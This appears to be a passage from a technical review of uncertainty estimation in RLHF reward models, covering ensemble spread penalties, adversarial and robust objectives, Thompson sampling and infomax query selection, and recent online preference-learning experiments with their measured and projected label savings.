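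In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an ensemble from five sets of low-rank corrections to one network. For a reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this meant training only 1.25 per cent of the parameters. Corrections trained in the ordinary way were too alike, so the researchers stacked one of the two thin matrices from each member's correction into a tall matrix and added a training term that favours a large nuclear norm, the sum of that matrix's singular values. If the members were identical, the stacked matrix would have the same rank as a single member's matrix. Rank is hard to optimise directly, and the nuclear norm is a practical substitute.

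Their reward is m − λ(σ − σ̄), where σ̄ is the average σ of the answers seen so far. Subtracting σ̄ from σ keeps the rewards on a steady scale without changing how answers to a prompt rank. The penalty uses the standard deviation instead of the variance, so it scales linearly with the scores and one outlying member has less influence. For answers A and B, σ is 1.58 and 0.14, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty lowers A's reward by 0.72 more than B's. With the variance, the difference was 1.24.

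Zhai and colleagues keep the KL penalty but argue that at first it does little to discourage a bad answer that the reward model overrates, whereas a penalty on the spread applies from the start. For a single answer, the KL penalty is close to zero, or even negative, until training has made the answer more probable than it was under the reference policy.

In Zhai and colleagues' summarisation experiment, a policy trained on the ensemble's mean score overoptimised, but one trained on the same ensemble with the spread penalty did not. Only the penalty differed, so this is better evidence for it than their comparison with standard RLHF, where the reward model also changed. The penalised policy had a lower reward score but a higher gold score. Zhai and colleagues concede that the penalty may be too conservative, especially for good answers only slightly outside the training data.

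*UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a different kind of reward model, cites a comparison in which low-rank ensembles resisted overoptimisation better than sets of linear heads.

Zhang and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the final features of a single reward model instead of an ensemble. Their formula is nearly the same as the Bayesian linear head's, except that their matrix M adds up the features of individual answers rather than the differences between paired answers. They compared a per-answer penalty based on this estimate, from one 7-billion-parameter reward model, with the same kind of penalty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 and human labellers together preferred the single model's policy in 64 per cent of comparisons and the ensemble's in 26 per cent.

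The result supports the argument about size, but it is weaker evidence about which measure of uncertainty is better, because the smaller models were probably worse at predicting preferences and a policy trained against them would do worse with any penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also uses one reward model, and penalises answers whose features are unusual compared with those of answers from the policy before reinforcement learning.

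### Reducing the caution

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the excess caution to penalising each answer separately. Suppose a policy writes two answers equally often. One ensemble member scores them 3 and 1, and the other scores them 1 and 3, so the policy's average reward is 2 under either member. Worst-case optimisation gives each answer its lower score, which reduces the average to 1. This assumes that both low scores are correct at once, although neither member gives both answers a low score.

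Their method, adversarial policy optimisation (AdvPO), considers the policy's answers together. It takes all the output weights that are plausible given the comparisons, finds the set that rates the policy lowest on average, and trains the policy to do well even under those weights. It measures the policy's average against that of a set of reference answers, such as good answers from users. The resulting penalty is

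b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g),

where g is the average feature list of the policy's answers minus that of the reference answers, and b sets how wide a range of weights counts as plausible. If two answers are uncertain in opposite directions, their contributions to g cancel. Per-answer penalties add up regardless. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is less conservative than a per-answer penalty, although their estimate of the plausible range rests on a theorem about infinitely wide networks.

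On the Reddit summaries, AdvPO won 75 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18 per cent. But AdvPO also used reference answers, which ordinary PPO did not have. When PPO had them too, AdvPO won 55 per cent and lost 39 per cent. This second result is a better measure of what AdvPO's treatment of uncertainty contributed.

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, temper worst-case optimisation by mixing in an ordinary reward:

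reward = w · (nominal reward) + (1 − w) · (lowest reward).

Their reward model has five heads on a shared network, and each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The nominal reward comes from the head with the smallest standard deviation, which they treat as the most confident. They argue that using only the lowest reward gives mediocre results everywhere and depends too heavily on how well the heads represent the real uncertainty. After 800 steps of PPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the blend with w = 0.4 gave 2.42 per cent higher accuracy across 16 benchmarks than the nominal reward alone.

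Yan and colleagues also argue that scoring an answer too low does less harm than scoring it too high. A prompt usually has many good answers, so a policy that misses one can find another, but overrating a bad answer can make the policy progressively worse. In their tests, training on the lowest of the five rewards beat training on the highest on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

Another of their experiments suggests that some of the protection from worst-case optimisation may come from weakening the training signal, which a developer could do without an ensemble. When they replaced the rewards with random numbers and trained for 200 steps, performance fell on nearly every benchmark. It fell most with a single random reward, less with the lowest of several random rewards, and least with a constant reward, which gives the policy nothing to learn. The lowest of several random numbers carries no information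 about which answers are overrated, but it varies less than a single random number, so it moves the policy less. The benchmarks also mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they are better at detecting damage to the model than at showing whether people prefer its answers.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward as it is and multiply the KL penalty by the variance. The policy maximises the average of

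m − βσ² · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)].

In the earlier example, the penalty for making A twice as probable is about 125 times the penalty for making B twice as probable, because A's variance is about 125 times B's. Subtracting the spread from the reward penalises a disputed answer even if the reference policy already produces it often, whereas Banerjee and colleagues' method penalises it only when training makes it more probable. They aim mainly to reduce the risk that training leaves the policy worse than it started, and they prove that, for a simplified version of their method, this risk is no higher than with an unweighted limit.

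Researchers trained 80 GPT-2 policies with the weighted penalty and 80 with ordinary PPO, using ten reward heads based on Gemma 2B. They used a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. With ordinary PPO, 29 per cent of policies ended up below the reference policy, compared with 5 per cent with the weighted penalty. The penalty did not lower the average reward, which was 0.34 with it and 0.31 without it, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

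*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives a much less favourable result. The researchers trained 40 policies of each kind and adjusted β so that both kinds ended equally far from the reference policy in KL. The reference policy's average reward was 0.19. Ordinary PPO raised it to 0.34 and the weighted penalty only to 0.22, a fifth of the gain. The weighted policies varied less, with a variance of 0.012 against 0.06, and Banerjee and Gopalan describe them as the safer choice. But if the results were roughly normally distributed, these figures imply that about 39 per cent of the weighted policies fell below the reference policy, compared with 27 per cent of the ordinary ones, because the weighted policies' average was so close to the reference policy's that even a small variation could take them below it.

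## The case for exploring: Thompson sampling from an ensemble

A penalty on the spread keeps the policy away from answers with uncertain scores, but it doesn't reduce that uncertainty. In the example of answers A and B, one member whose score differed from the others was enough for the penalty to make the policy prefer B. If nobody labels A or a similar answer, the policy will keep preferring B even if A is better. Asking a person to compare the two would require only one label.

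Researchers who favour exploration argue that uncertainty shows where a new label would be most useful, and that a policy that always avoids uncertain answers leaves good ones undiscovered. This argument applies only when the developer can collect more labels. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, take it furthest. They reason that rating an idea is easier than having it, so if a language model generates millions of ideas and one is brilliant, enough human ratings could teach a reward model to pick it out, even if no rater would have thought of it. Such an idea would probably look unfamiliar to the reward model, so a penalty on uncertainty would count against it. They speculate that efficient exploration could bring superhuman creativity forward by decades.

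### Thompson sampling with two arms

Deciding what to try next is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several arms with unknown payout rates and learns about an arm only by pulling it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one arm has paid out 600 times in 1,000 pulls and another twice in 5. If every payout rate was equally likely beforehand, the best estimates are now 60 per cent for the first arm and 43 per cent for the second.

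A greedy gambler always pulls the arm with the highest estimate. Further pulls of the first arm will hardly change its estimate, so the gambler will probably never return to the second. But five pulls are weak evidence, and there is still an 18 per cent chance that the second arm is better.

William Thompson proposed an alternative in 1933, for clinical trials. In each round, the gambler randomly draws a payout rate for each arm from the distribution that fits the results so far, then pulls the arm with the higher draw. Draws for the first arm all fall close to 60 per cent, while draws for the second vary widely and are higher in 18 per cent of rounds. The gambler therefore pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best. If the next pull of the second arm pays out, its share of the pulls rises to 29 per cent, and if not, it falls to 10 per cent.

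Thompson sampling wastes fewer pulls than trying a random arm now and then. A third arm that had paid out 400 times in 1,000 would almost certainly be worse than the first, so Thompson sampling would practically never pull it, whereas random exploration would pull it as often as it pulled the second.

Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, tested Thompson sampling on content moderation. A language model reads a comment and decides whether to publish it. Publishing a toxic comment incurs a large loss, while withholding a comment brings no gain or loss and doesn't reveal whether it was toxic. A system that withholds every doubtful comment therefore never learns which of them were fine. Thompson sampling consistently did better than a greedy policy with every method they used to estimate uncertainty. They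 did not try ensembles, which they considered too computationally demanding for large models.

### From payouts to comparisons

Raters choose between two answers instead of scoring each one, so every round needs a pair. In *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, Wu and Liu (2016) choose the pair by drawing twice, independently, and taking the top arm from each draw. Their method allows both draws to pick the same arm. Comparing an arm with itself reveals nothing, but it does no harm if that arm is the best. Wu and Liu also use confidence bounds to rule out arms that are very unlikely to win.

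Dwaracherla and colleagues simplified the method for language models, with an ensemble of reward models as the source of the draws:

1. The language model writes a set of candidate answers to a prompt.
2. The algorithm draws one member of the ensemble at random and takes the answer which that member scores highest.
3. It draws again until it finds a member with a different top answer. After 30 failed attempts, it takes a random candidate instead.
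4. A rater chooses between the two answers, and every member trains on the result.

Suppose six of ten ensemble members give their highest score to answer P, three to Q and one to R. The rater sees P against Q about 71 per cent of the time and P against R about 22 per cent. An answer that no member ranks first reaches the rater only as an occasional random candidate, however widely its scores vary, so the rater mostly compares answers that each have some chance of being the best.

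An earlier proposal, *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023), kept an ensemble of language models and had one randomly drawn member write both answers to a prompt, so answers from different members were never compared.

### Why a random member can stand in for the posterior

The gambler draws from the posterior distribution, which nobody can compute for the reward functions of a large neural network. *Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) approximates it with the same kind of randomness as random prior functions. It fits each member to its own randomly altered version of the data and of the prior, the beliefs held before any data arrived.

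The case of a single unknown number shows how this works. Suppose its prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and n measurements y₁, …, yₙ each contain noise of variance 1. The posterior is then normal with mean (y₁ + … + yₙ)/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). To build a member, draw a starting guess g from the prior, add a fresh random error of variance 1 to each measurement, and fit:

member = [g + (y₁ + e₁) + … + (yₙ + eₙ)]/(n + 1).

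The guess and the errors have mean zero, so the members are centred on the posterior mean. The sum of the guess and the errors has variance n + 1, and dividing the sum by n + 1 reduces the variance to 1/(n + 1), which is the posterior variance. Picking a member at random is therefore the same as drawing from the posterior.

Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble follows only half of this recipe. Its loss function pulls each member towards its own random starting weights, which serve as g, but the members all learn from the same unaltered labels. In the example, leaving out the errors would shrink the members' standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 after three measurements, and from 0.1 to 0.01 after 99, so the ensemble would become confident much too quickly. Other sources of randomness in neural networks may restore some of the spread, but not necessarily the right amount.

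A second difficulty is that the exact result holds only if the choice of what to measure does not depend on the members, and in Thompson sampling it does. Lu and Van Roy published a bound on how much this worsens performance, but the proof had a flaw. They later worked with Qin, Wen and colleagues on *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022), which gave the first sound bound, for linear problems with normally distributed noise. It limits the regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time, to the bound for exact Thompson sampling plus a term that vanishes as the ensemble grows. To keep that term from dominating, the ensemble needs roughly as many members as the number of options times the number of rounds, divided by the number of features. With 20 options, 10,000 rounds and 100 features, that is 2,000 members. Qin and colleagues suspect that a better proof would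 need fewer, but for now the case for ensembles of 10 or 20 rests on experiments.

Ensembles can help distinguish a lack of data from real randomness, which is also useful for choosing what to test. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example in which every arm but one pays out at random half the time, and the last arm either always pays or never does, with equal probability. The predicted chance of a payout on the next pull is 50 per cent for every arm. But following a randomly drawn member of a good ensemble means choosing the last arm half the time, and a single pull of that arm shows whether it always pays or never does.

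### The first large test on language models

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways to choose which answers a rater sees. For each prompt, from an Anthropic dataset of requests for help, Google's small language model Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and each scheme selected two:

- Passive exploration, the usual practice, takes two answers at random.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and picks an answer with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is its score. A small τ strongly favours high scores.
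- Infomax takes the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across the ensemble.
- Double Thompson sampling works as described above.

The ensemble consisted of ten small heads on Gemini Nano's frozen features, and larger ensembles did little better. The researchers updated the reward models after every 32 labels. They measured progress by using the current reward model to pick the best of 100 new answers, then comparing that answer with an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

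A reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the human raters. It agreed with people on about 75 per cent of held-out helpfulness comparisons. It sampled each choice from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so if shown the same pair twice, it would give the same verdict only 62 per cent of the time on average. The labels were therefore about as inconsistent as if each had come from a different person. But the reward models trained on these labels also assumed the Bradley-Terry formula, so the experiment doesn't test how they handle real choices that depart from it.

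Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed roughly 3,000 queries to match the quality that passive exploration reached with 30,000. It also needed far fewer than Boltzmann exploration, the best scheme without an uncertainty estimate. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, probably because it uses labels on any uncertain comparison, including those between answers already known from earlier labels to be poor. Dwaracherla and colleagues believe the reduction in queries grows with the amount of feedback, though they call their curves inconclusive.

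One prompt shows how uncertainty helped. The simulated rater preferred the first of two answers 57.5 per cent of the time, but under both Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling, the reward model at some point wrongly scored the second higher. Double Thompson sampling kept testing the first answer because the ensemble's range of plausible predictions still included some in which it was preferred, and this testing corrected the mistake. Under Boltzmann exploration, which had no such range, the mistake was never corrected.

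The experiment did not update the language model, so the reward model could only choose among answers written by the original Gemini Nano. Best-of-100 is also mild optimisation, at about 3.6 nats, so it gives little idea of how a reward model trained this way would hold up under PPO. Asghari and colleagues, an overlapping team, have since updated the reward model and the language model together as labels arrived.

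### Updating the policy as well

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had already combined Thompson sampling with continuous training of the policy, in a method called SEA. The exact algorithm would draw a reward function from the posterior, find the answer it rates highest among all possible texts, choose a second answer for comparison, and update the posterior with the rater's preference. Liu and colleagues consider this impractical because nobody can compute the posterior for a large network or search every possible text, and because even a perfect posterior over rewards would not provide a model that can write answers.

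SEA replaces the posterior with 20 heads on a frozen network of 0.4 billion parameters. It samples 20 answers from the current policy and picks among those instead of searching all texts. Twenty samples have an 18 per cent chance of including one from the policy's best 1 per cent, so the search depends on the policy improving.

The policy trains after every batch with a direct method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The rater labels about 70 per cent of the policy's training pairs, and randomly drawn ensemble members label the rest. Training on the members' labels pushes the policy towards answers that individual members score highly, which makes the 20 samples a better substitute for a full search. The reward model never trains on these artificial labels, because it would be learning from its own predictions.

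Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and 50,000 queries. An 8-billion-parameter reward model acted as the rater. At all three sizes, and with three direct methods, SEA beat both training on a fixed dataset and training on randomly chosen pairs from the current policy. It needed between a fifth and a half as many queries as random pairs to reach a given win rate. Two rival exploration methods without an ensemble became less effective as the models grew. APL learned much faster than random pairs at 1 billion parameters but no faster at 6.9 billion, and XPO helped slightly at the smallest size but fell short at the larger ones. SEA also did best when the language model GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as rater, although the results were noisier.

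The researchers also ran a 1-billion-parameter version that explored in the same way as Dwaracherla and colleagues and left the language model fixed. It stopped improving once its reward model had converged, which supports the view that the fixed language model limited the earlier experiment.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) retested SEA on newer models and added a way to use fewer labels. Double Thompson sampling requests a label even when every ensemble member ranks the same answer first. In AERO, each member votes for one of 20 answers, and AERO sends the prompt to the rater only if the votes are widely scattered. Otherwise the ensemble labels a pair itself. The table gives final length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with a fixed set of answers, with the number of queries in brackets.

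| Model | Before training | DPO on random pairs | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama 3, 8B | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, SEA had matched the final score of DPO on random pairs after 9,300 queries, about a quarter as many as DPO used. Each method was run only once, but the comparison is valuable because the judge was not the model that supplied the training labels.

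Singhal and colleagues also tested whether disagreement shows where labels help most. When they chose the same share of prompts for the rater at random, the policy did worse at every label budget they compared. However, if the ensemble members agree on a wrong answer, AERO trains the policy on their mistake and no rater sees it.

### Two aims of exploration

Thompson sampling suits a gambler who wants to win as much as possible while playing. A gambler who only needs to find out which arm is better should pull the second arm almost every time, because the first arm's rate is already well known. Thompson sampling pulls the second arm only 18 per cent of the time.

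Liu and colleagues apply this distinction to language models. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to compare. Both need to be good because the user came for help. Double Thompson sampling is therefore the natural choice. Paid annotators can read poor answers without harm, and the developer cares only about the final policy. For that case, SEA picks the first answer by Thompson sampling, then pairs it with the answer whose predicted chance of beating it varies most across the ensemble.

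In a test at 1 billion parameters, double Thompson sampling showed the rater the best answers during training but improved the policy most slowly. SEA's scheme for paid annotators improved the policy fastest. Choosing the most uncertain pair, regardless of quality, improved it second fastest but showed the rater the worst answers.

This ranking conflicts with Dwaracherla and colleagues' result. They too measured only final quality, yet double Thompson sampling beat infomax by a wide margin. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments used the labels differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues used them only to train a reward model, which then picked the best of 100 answers, so comparisons between the leading candidates were the most useful. In SEA, the policy also learns directly from each pair, and it learns little from two answers that are almost equally good. The experiments also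 measured uncertainty differently. Infomax used the spread of choice probabilities, while Liu and colleagues used the spread of score differences, and these measures can select different pairs.

The advice for live products has less evidence behind it than the advice for paid annotation. Liu and colleagues used a simulated rater to measure the quality of answers during training, and Singhal and colleagues did not study the live setting. Real users can ignore the question or leave after a poor answer, and neither simulation includes these behaviors.

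## Asking people about the answers on which the ensemble disagrees

Infomax, the rule of asking raters about the most uncertain pair, did poorly in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment, probably because it used up labels on poor answers. In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it in a much larger experiment and reported a more than tenfold reduction in the labels needed. Infomax probably did better there partly because their policy improved as the labels came in, so it produced fewer poor answers to ask about.

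### What makes a comparison informative

For each pair of candidate answers, every member of the ensemble predicts the probability that a rater will choose the first. The rater sees the pair for which these predictions have the largest variance.

Suppose the four members of an ensemble each predict the probability that a rater will prefer the first of two answers. For one pair of answers, all four predict 0.5. For another pair, two predict 0.1 and two predict 0.9. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second. A rater's choice on the first pair favours no member over another, because all four predict an even split. On the second pair, at least two members are badly wrong, and a single choice is evidence of which.

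Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose all four members are equally credible before the rater chooses the first answer of the disputed pair. The members that predicted 0.9 then become nine times as credible as those that predicted 0.1, and the ensemble's forecast for the next rater rises from 50 to 82 per cent. On the undisputed pair, the forecast stays at 50 per cent. In general, the forecast rises by Var/p̄, so the variance is a fairly direct measure of how much one label would change the forecast.

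A closely related measure is the expected information gain,

gain = H(p̄) − average of H(pᵢ),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of a choice with probability p. The term H(p̄) is the total uncertainty about what the rater will choose. The average of H(pᵢ) is the part that would remain even if the developer knew which member was right. The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the undisputed pair and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the disputed one.

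Variance and information gain usually rank pairs of answers similarly, but not always. Two members that predict probabilities of 0.41 and 0.59 that a rater will prefer the first answer have the same variance as two that predict 0.01 and 0.19. The information gain is 0.02 bits in the first case and 0.08 in the second, because if the rater does prefer the first answer in the second case, that almost rules out the member that predicted 0.01.

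*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from a different intuition, that near-ties are informative to ask about because they are the most ambiguous pairs. This is right for a near-tie that nobody has examined, such as the disputed pair above, whose average forecast is also 50 per cent, but wrong for a pair that the members already agree is close.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared three selection rules on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running and twirling a pen. Each rule used small reward models to select 60 comparisons from a pool of 150,000, based on information gain, the entropy of the average forecast, or the split in the models' votes for a winner. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five uncertainty methods tested, and an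 ensemble of five networks benefited most from it. Entropy did worst. The vote split fell between them, perhaps because it treats predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 as complete disagreement.

### The DeepMind experiment

Asghari and colleagues' policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences. They gave it 200,000 prompts on subjects from coding to reading comprehension, in batches of 64. Each batch went through the same steps:

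1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs.
2. Each of the 100 ensemble members predicts the choice probability for every pair, and the pair with the largest variance goes to the rater.
3. The rater, a simulator built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, chooses one of the two answers.
4. The reward model trains on the 64 choices.
5. The policy trains on the reward model's predictions, and the updated policy writes the answers for the next batch.

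The reward model has a main head as well as the ensemble heads. The main head and the network beneath it train on the choices first. The ensemble heads then train on the same choices while the network stays fixed. *RewardUQ* found that small heads on a permanently frozen network depend heavily on the model they start from, and letting the main head update the network may ease that problem. The ensemble heads add less than 5 per cent to the number of parameters.

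The ensemble's only job is to choose questions. The policy trains on the main head's scores, and nothing in its reward penalises or favours uncertain answers. For an answer y compared with another answer y′, the training signal is

signal = P(y beats y′) − ½ + ε.

A positive signal makes y more probable and a negative one less probable. Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant ε an affirmative nudge. If the reward model gives y a 70 per cent chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are +0.2 for y and −0.2 for y′. With an ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15.

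Without this constant, online training improved the policy for a while and then performance collapsed. Lowering the learning rate, or going back to a version from before the collapse, gave worse results than adding the constant. A plausible explanation is that training without the constant lowers the probability of some sampled answers as strongly as it raises the probability of others, and the probability removed from a rejected answer can shift to text that nobody has scored. Asghari and colleagues found the fix by experiment and do not derive it.

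They also changed the KL penalty, replacing the frozen reference policy with an anchor, a moving average of the policy's own past weights:

new anchor = η · old anchor + (1 − η) · current weights,

with η between 0 and 1. A frozen reference limits how far the policy can move in total. A moving anchor follows the policy, so it mainly limits how fast the policy moves. Protection against overoptimisation then has to come largely from the fresh labels, which correct the reward model on the kind of answers that the policy currently writes.

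The policy learns from many more pairs than the rater sees. For each labelled prompt, it trains on the labelled pair and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers. It then trains, without new labels, on two pairs of top- and bottom-scoring answers for each of 64 other prompts.

### The measured gain and the projected one

Performance here is the win rate, the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting model's, over 1,000 prompts held out from training. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Offline training collects every comparison from the starting policy, fits a reward model to them, and only then trains the policy.

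Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would bring a 1,000-fold gain. They did not measure this. They fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)⁻ᵇ

to the win rate after n labels, with separate values of a and b for each method, and extended both curves. Under this formula the gain grows as a power of n. To go from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for their method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.8, the same starting point would lead to a gain of about 230.

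Unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured, the 1,000-fold gain is a guess about the shape of two curves. The projection also requires knowing how offline training would perform with a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the baseline had. The formula assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison. If offline training levels off at a lower win rate than the new method, no number of offline labels would let it match the new method, and the ratio would be meaningless.

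### How much comes from learning online

The experiment included two methods between offline training and the full method. Periodic training collects 25,600 labels, trains a new reward model and policy, and then collects the next 25,600 labels on that policy's answers. Plain online training updates both models after every 64 labels, like the full method, but shows the rater two of the 16 answers at random. Both did much better than offline training over the whole run. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that neither performed as well as the full method.

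Comparing plain online training with the full method is a fairly clean test of the uncertainty model. The two differ in how they choose pairs of answers and in the shape of the reward model's head, but Asghari and colleagues found that a larger head didn't help the other methods. So choosing pairs by variance appears to save labels.

The saving may not require a good estimate of uncertainty. In one of their examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of answers with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the largest was "positive" and "Neutral." The ensemble had not yet been trained on any labels, so its members differed only in their random weights. Any random head gives similar scores to answers with similar features, so at this stage the rule was in effect choosing dissimilar answers. Comparing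 it with a rule that picks the two most dissimilar answers would show what the learned part of the uncertainty adds.

The step from offline to online training is harder to interpret because the offline baseline also lacked the nudge and trained its policy on random pairs instead of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Some of the difference may be due to these changes rather than to where the labels came from. Comparing against periodic training at 20,000 labels doesn't separate these effects, because periodic training has not yet replaced its starting policy by then. The tenfold figure therefore measures the combined effect of all the changes, and dividing it between online learning and uncertainty would take further experiments.

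There are independent reasons to expect online collection to help. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts. Offline collection of 200,000 pairs will include about 40 such answers. If early training raises the rate to one in 100, the next 20,000 pairs will include about 400. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) formalizes this with a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed by any learner that samples only from the starting policy. Such learners need exponentially more comparisons than those that sample from the current policy.

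Experiments on a different problem, tuning models across languages, suggest the same conclusion. *CroCo* (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on its own preference pairs, and results improved in 10 of 14 settings. When EuroLLM trained on pairs from another model, aya-3B, the gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often zero or slightly negative. Poor quality alone does not explain this difference, because aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own pairs.

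When the answers all come from the policy, however, ensemble disagreement can pick out an unusual answer only once the policy has written it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training as mostly reshaping what a model already does, because it remains constrained by what the model produces. In the DeepMind experiment, an answer that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts would appear among the 16 candidates for only about one prompt in 625. The experiment also sampled from only the five most likely tokens at each step, so an answer that needed the sixth could not appear at all.

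### When random pairs do as well

Asghari and colleagues chose not to publish enough detail for others to reproduce their results, and their prompts come from an internal collection. Other groups have tested related methods, with mixed results.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt, used an ensemble of small heads to choose one pair of answers per prompt, and had a language model judge them. They then trained a new reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter policy on the finished dataset. Their version of infomax chooses the pair with the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds on the choice probability. They also introduced two rules for choosing pairs with a large difference in quality. DRTS pairs the answer that one random draw from the ensemble rates highest with the answer that another draw rates lowest.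 DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the highest upper bound on the probability that one answer beats the other. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points.

| Selection rule | Policy trained with DPO, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
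| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Infomax led to a clearly worse policy than choosing at random did, but its reward model was 1.9 points better, just short of the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant.

The policy result may be compatible with the DeepMind one because the two experiments used the labels differently. This policy, like SEA's, learned directly from the labelled pairs, and uncertain pairs are often too evenly matched to be good training examples. In the DeepMind experiment, the labels trained the reward model, which then supplied the policy with pairs of extremes much like those that DRTS selects. It therefore seems useful to ask raters about uncertain pairs, but not to train a policy directly on them.

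The source of the answers may explain the weak result for reward models. Thirty different models write very different answers, so a random pair is usually informative. Sixteen samples from one policy, however, include many near-copies, so random selection wastes labels on pairs like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a problem for this explanation, because its candidates came from the current policy and active selection still brought almost no gain in win rate over random selection. Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and found that each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. But their selection rule, APL, uses no ensemble. It chooses prompts on which the policy's answers have high entropy, then pairs with a large difference in the reward implied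 by the policy. High entropy may only mean that a prompt has many good answers, so the result counts against this substitute for epistemic uncertainty more than against ensembles. However, Gleave and Irving also failed to beat random selection with an early ensemble.

APL did help preserve benchmark accuracy. When Oh and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for harmlessness with random pairs, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points under two of the judges. With APL, it hardly changed. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger models.

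### Simulated and human raters

In the DeepMind experiment, the simulator that supplied the labels also scored the resulting policy. If the simulator overrates some habit, such as a confident tone, a policy that picks up the habit gets a higher win rate. A method that needs fewer labels to learn the simulator's preferences will also learn its mistakes sooner. Such scores can be misleading. When Oh and colleagues trained policies against a small reward model, the policies often won more than 90 per cent of comparisons scored by that same model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro is a far better judge, so the distortion is probably smaller, but measuring it would require a different judge.

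The amount of noise in the simulated labels is probably not the main weakness. This simulated rater, like the one in the 2024 experiment, sometimes gives inconsistent labels, as people do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when their original preference had been slight, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

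People differ from one another in systematic ways, but the simulator has only one reward function, and the ensemble is trained to learn only one. When Zhou and Biyik tried their five methods on crowdsourced human labels, the advantage seen with simulated labels disappeared, and none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. They suspect that the labels mixed several sets of preferences, which no single reward function could fit. This is weak evidence about language models, because the experiment used 60 labels per task and robot movements instead of text, but it does test the methods with real people.

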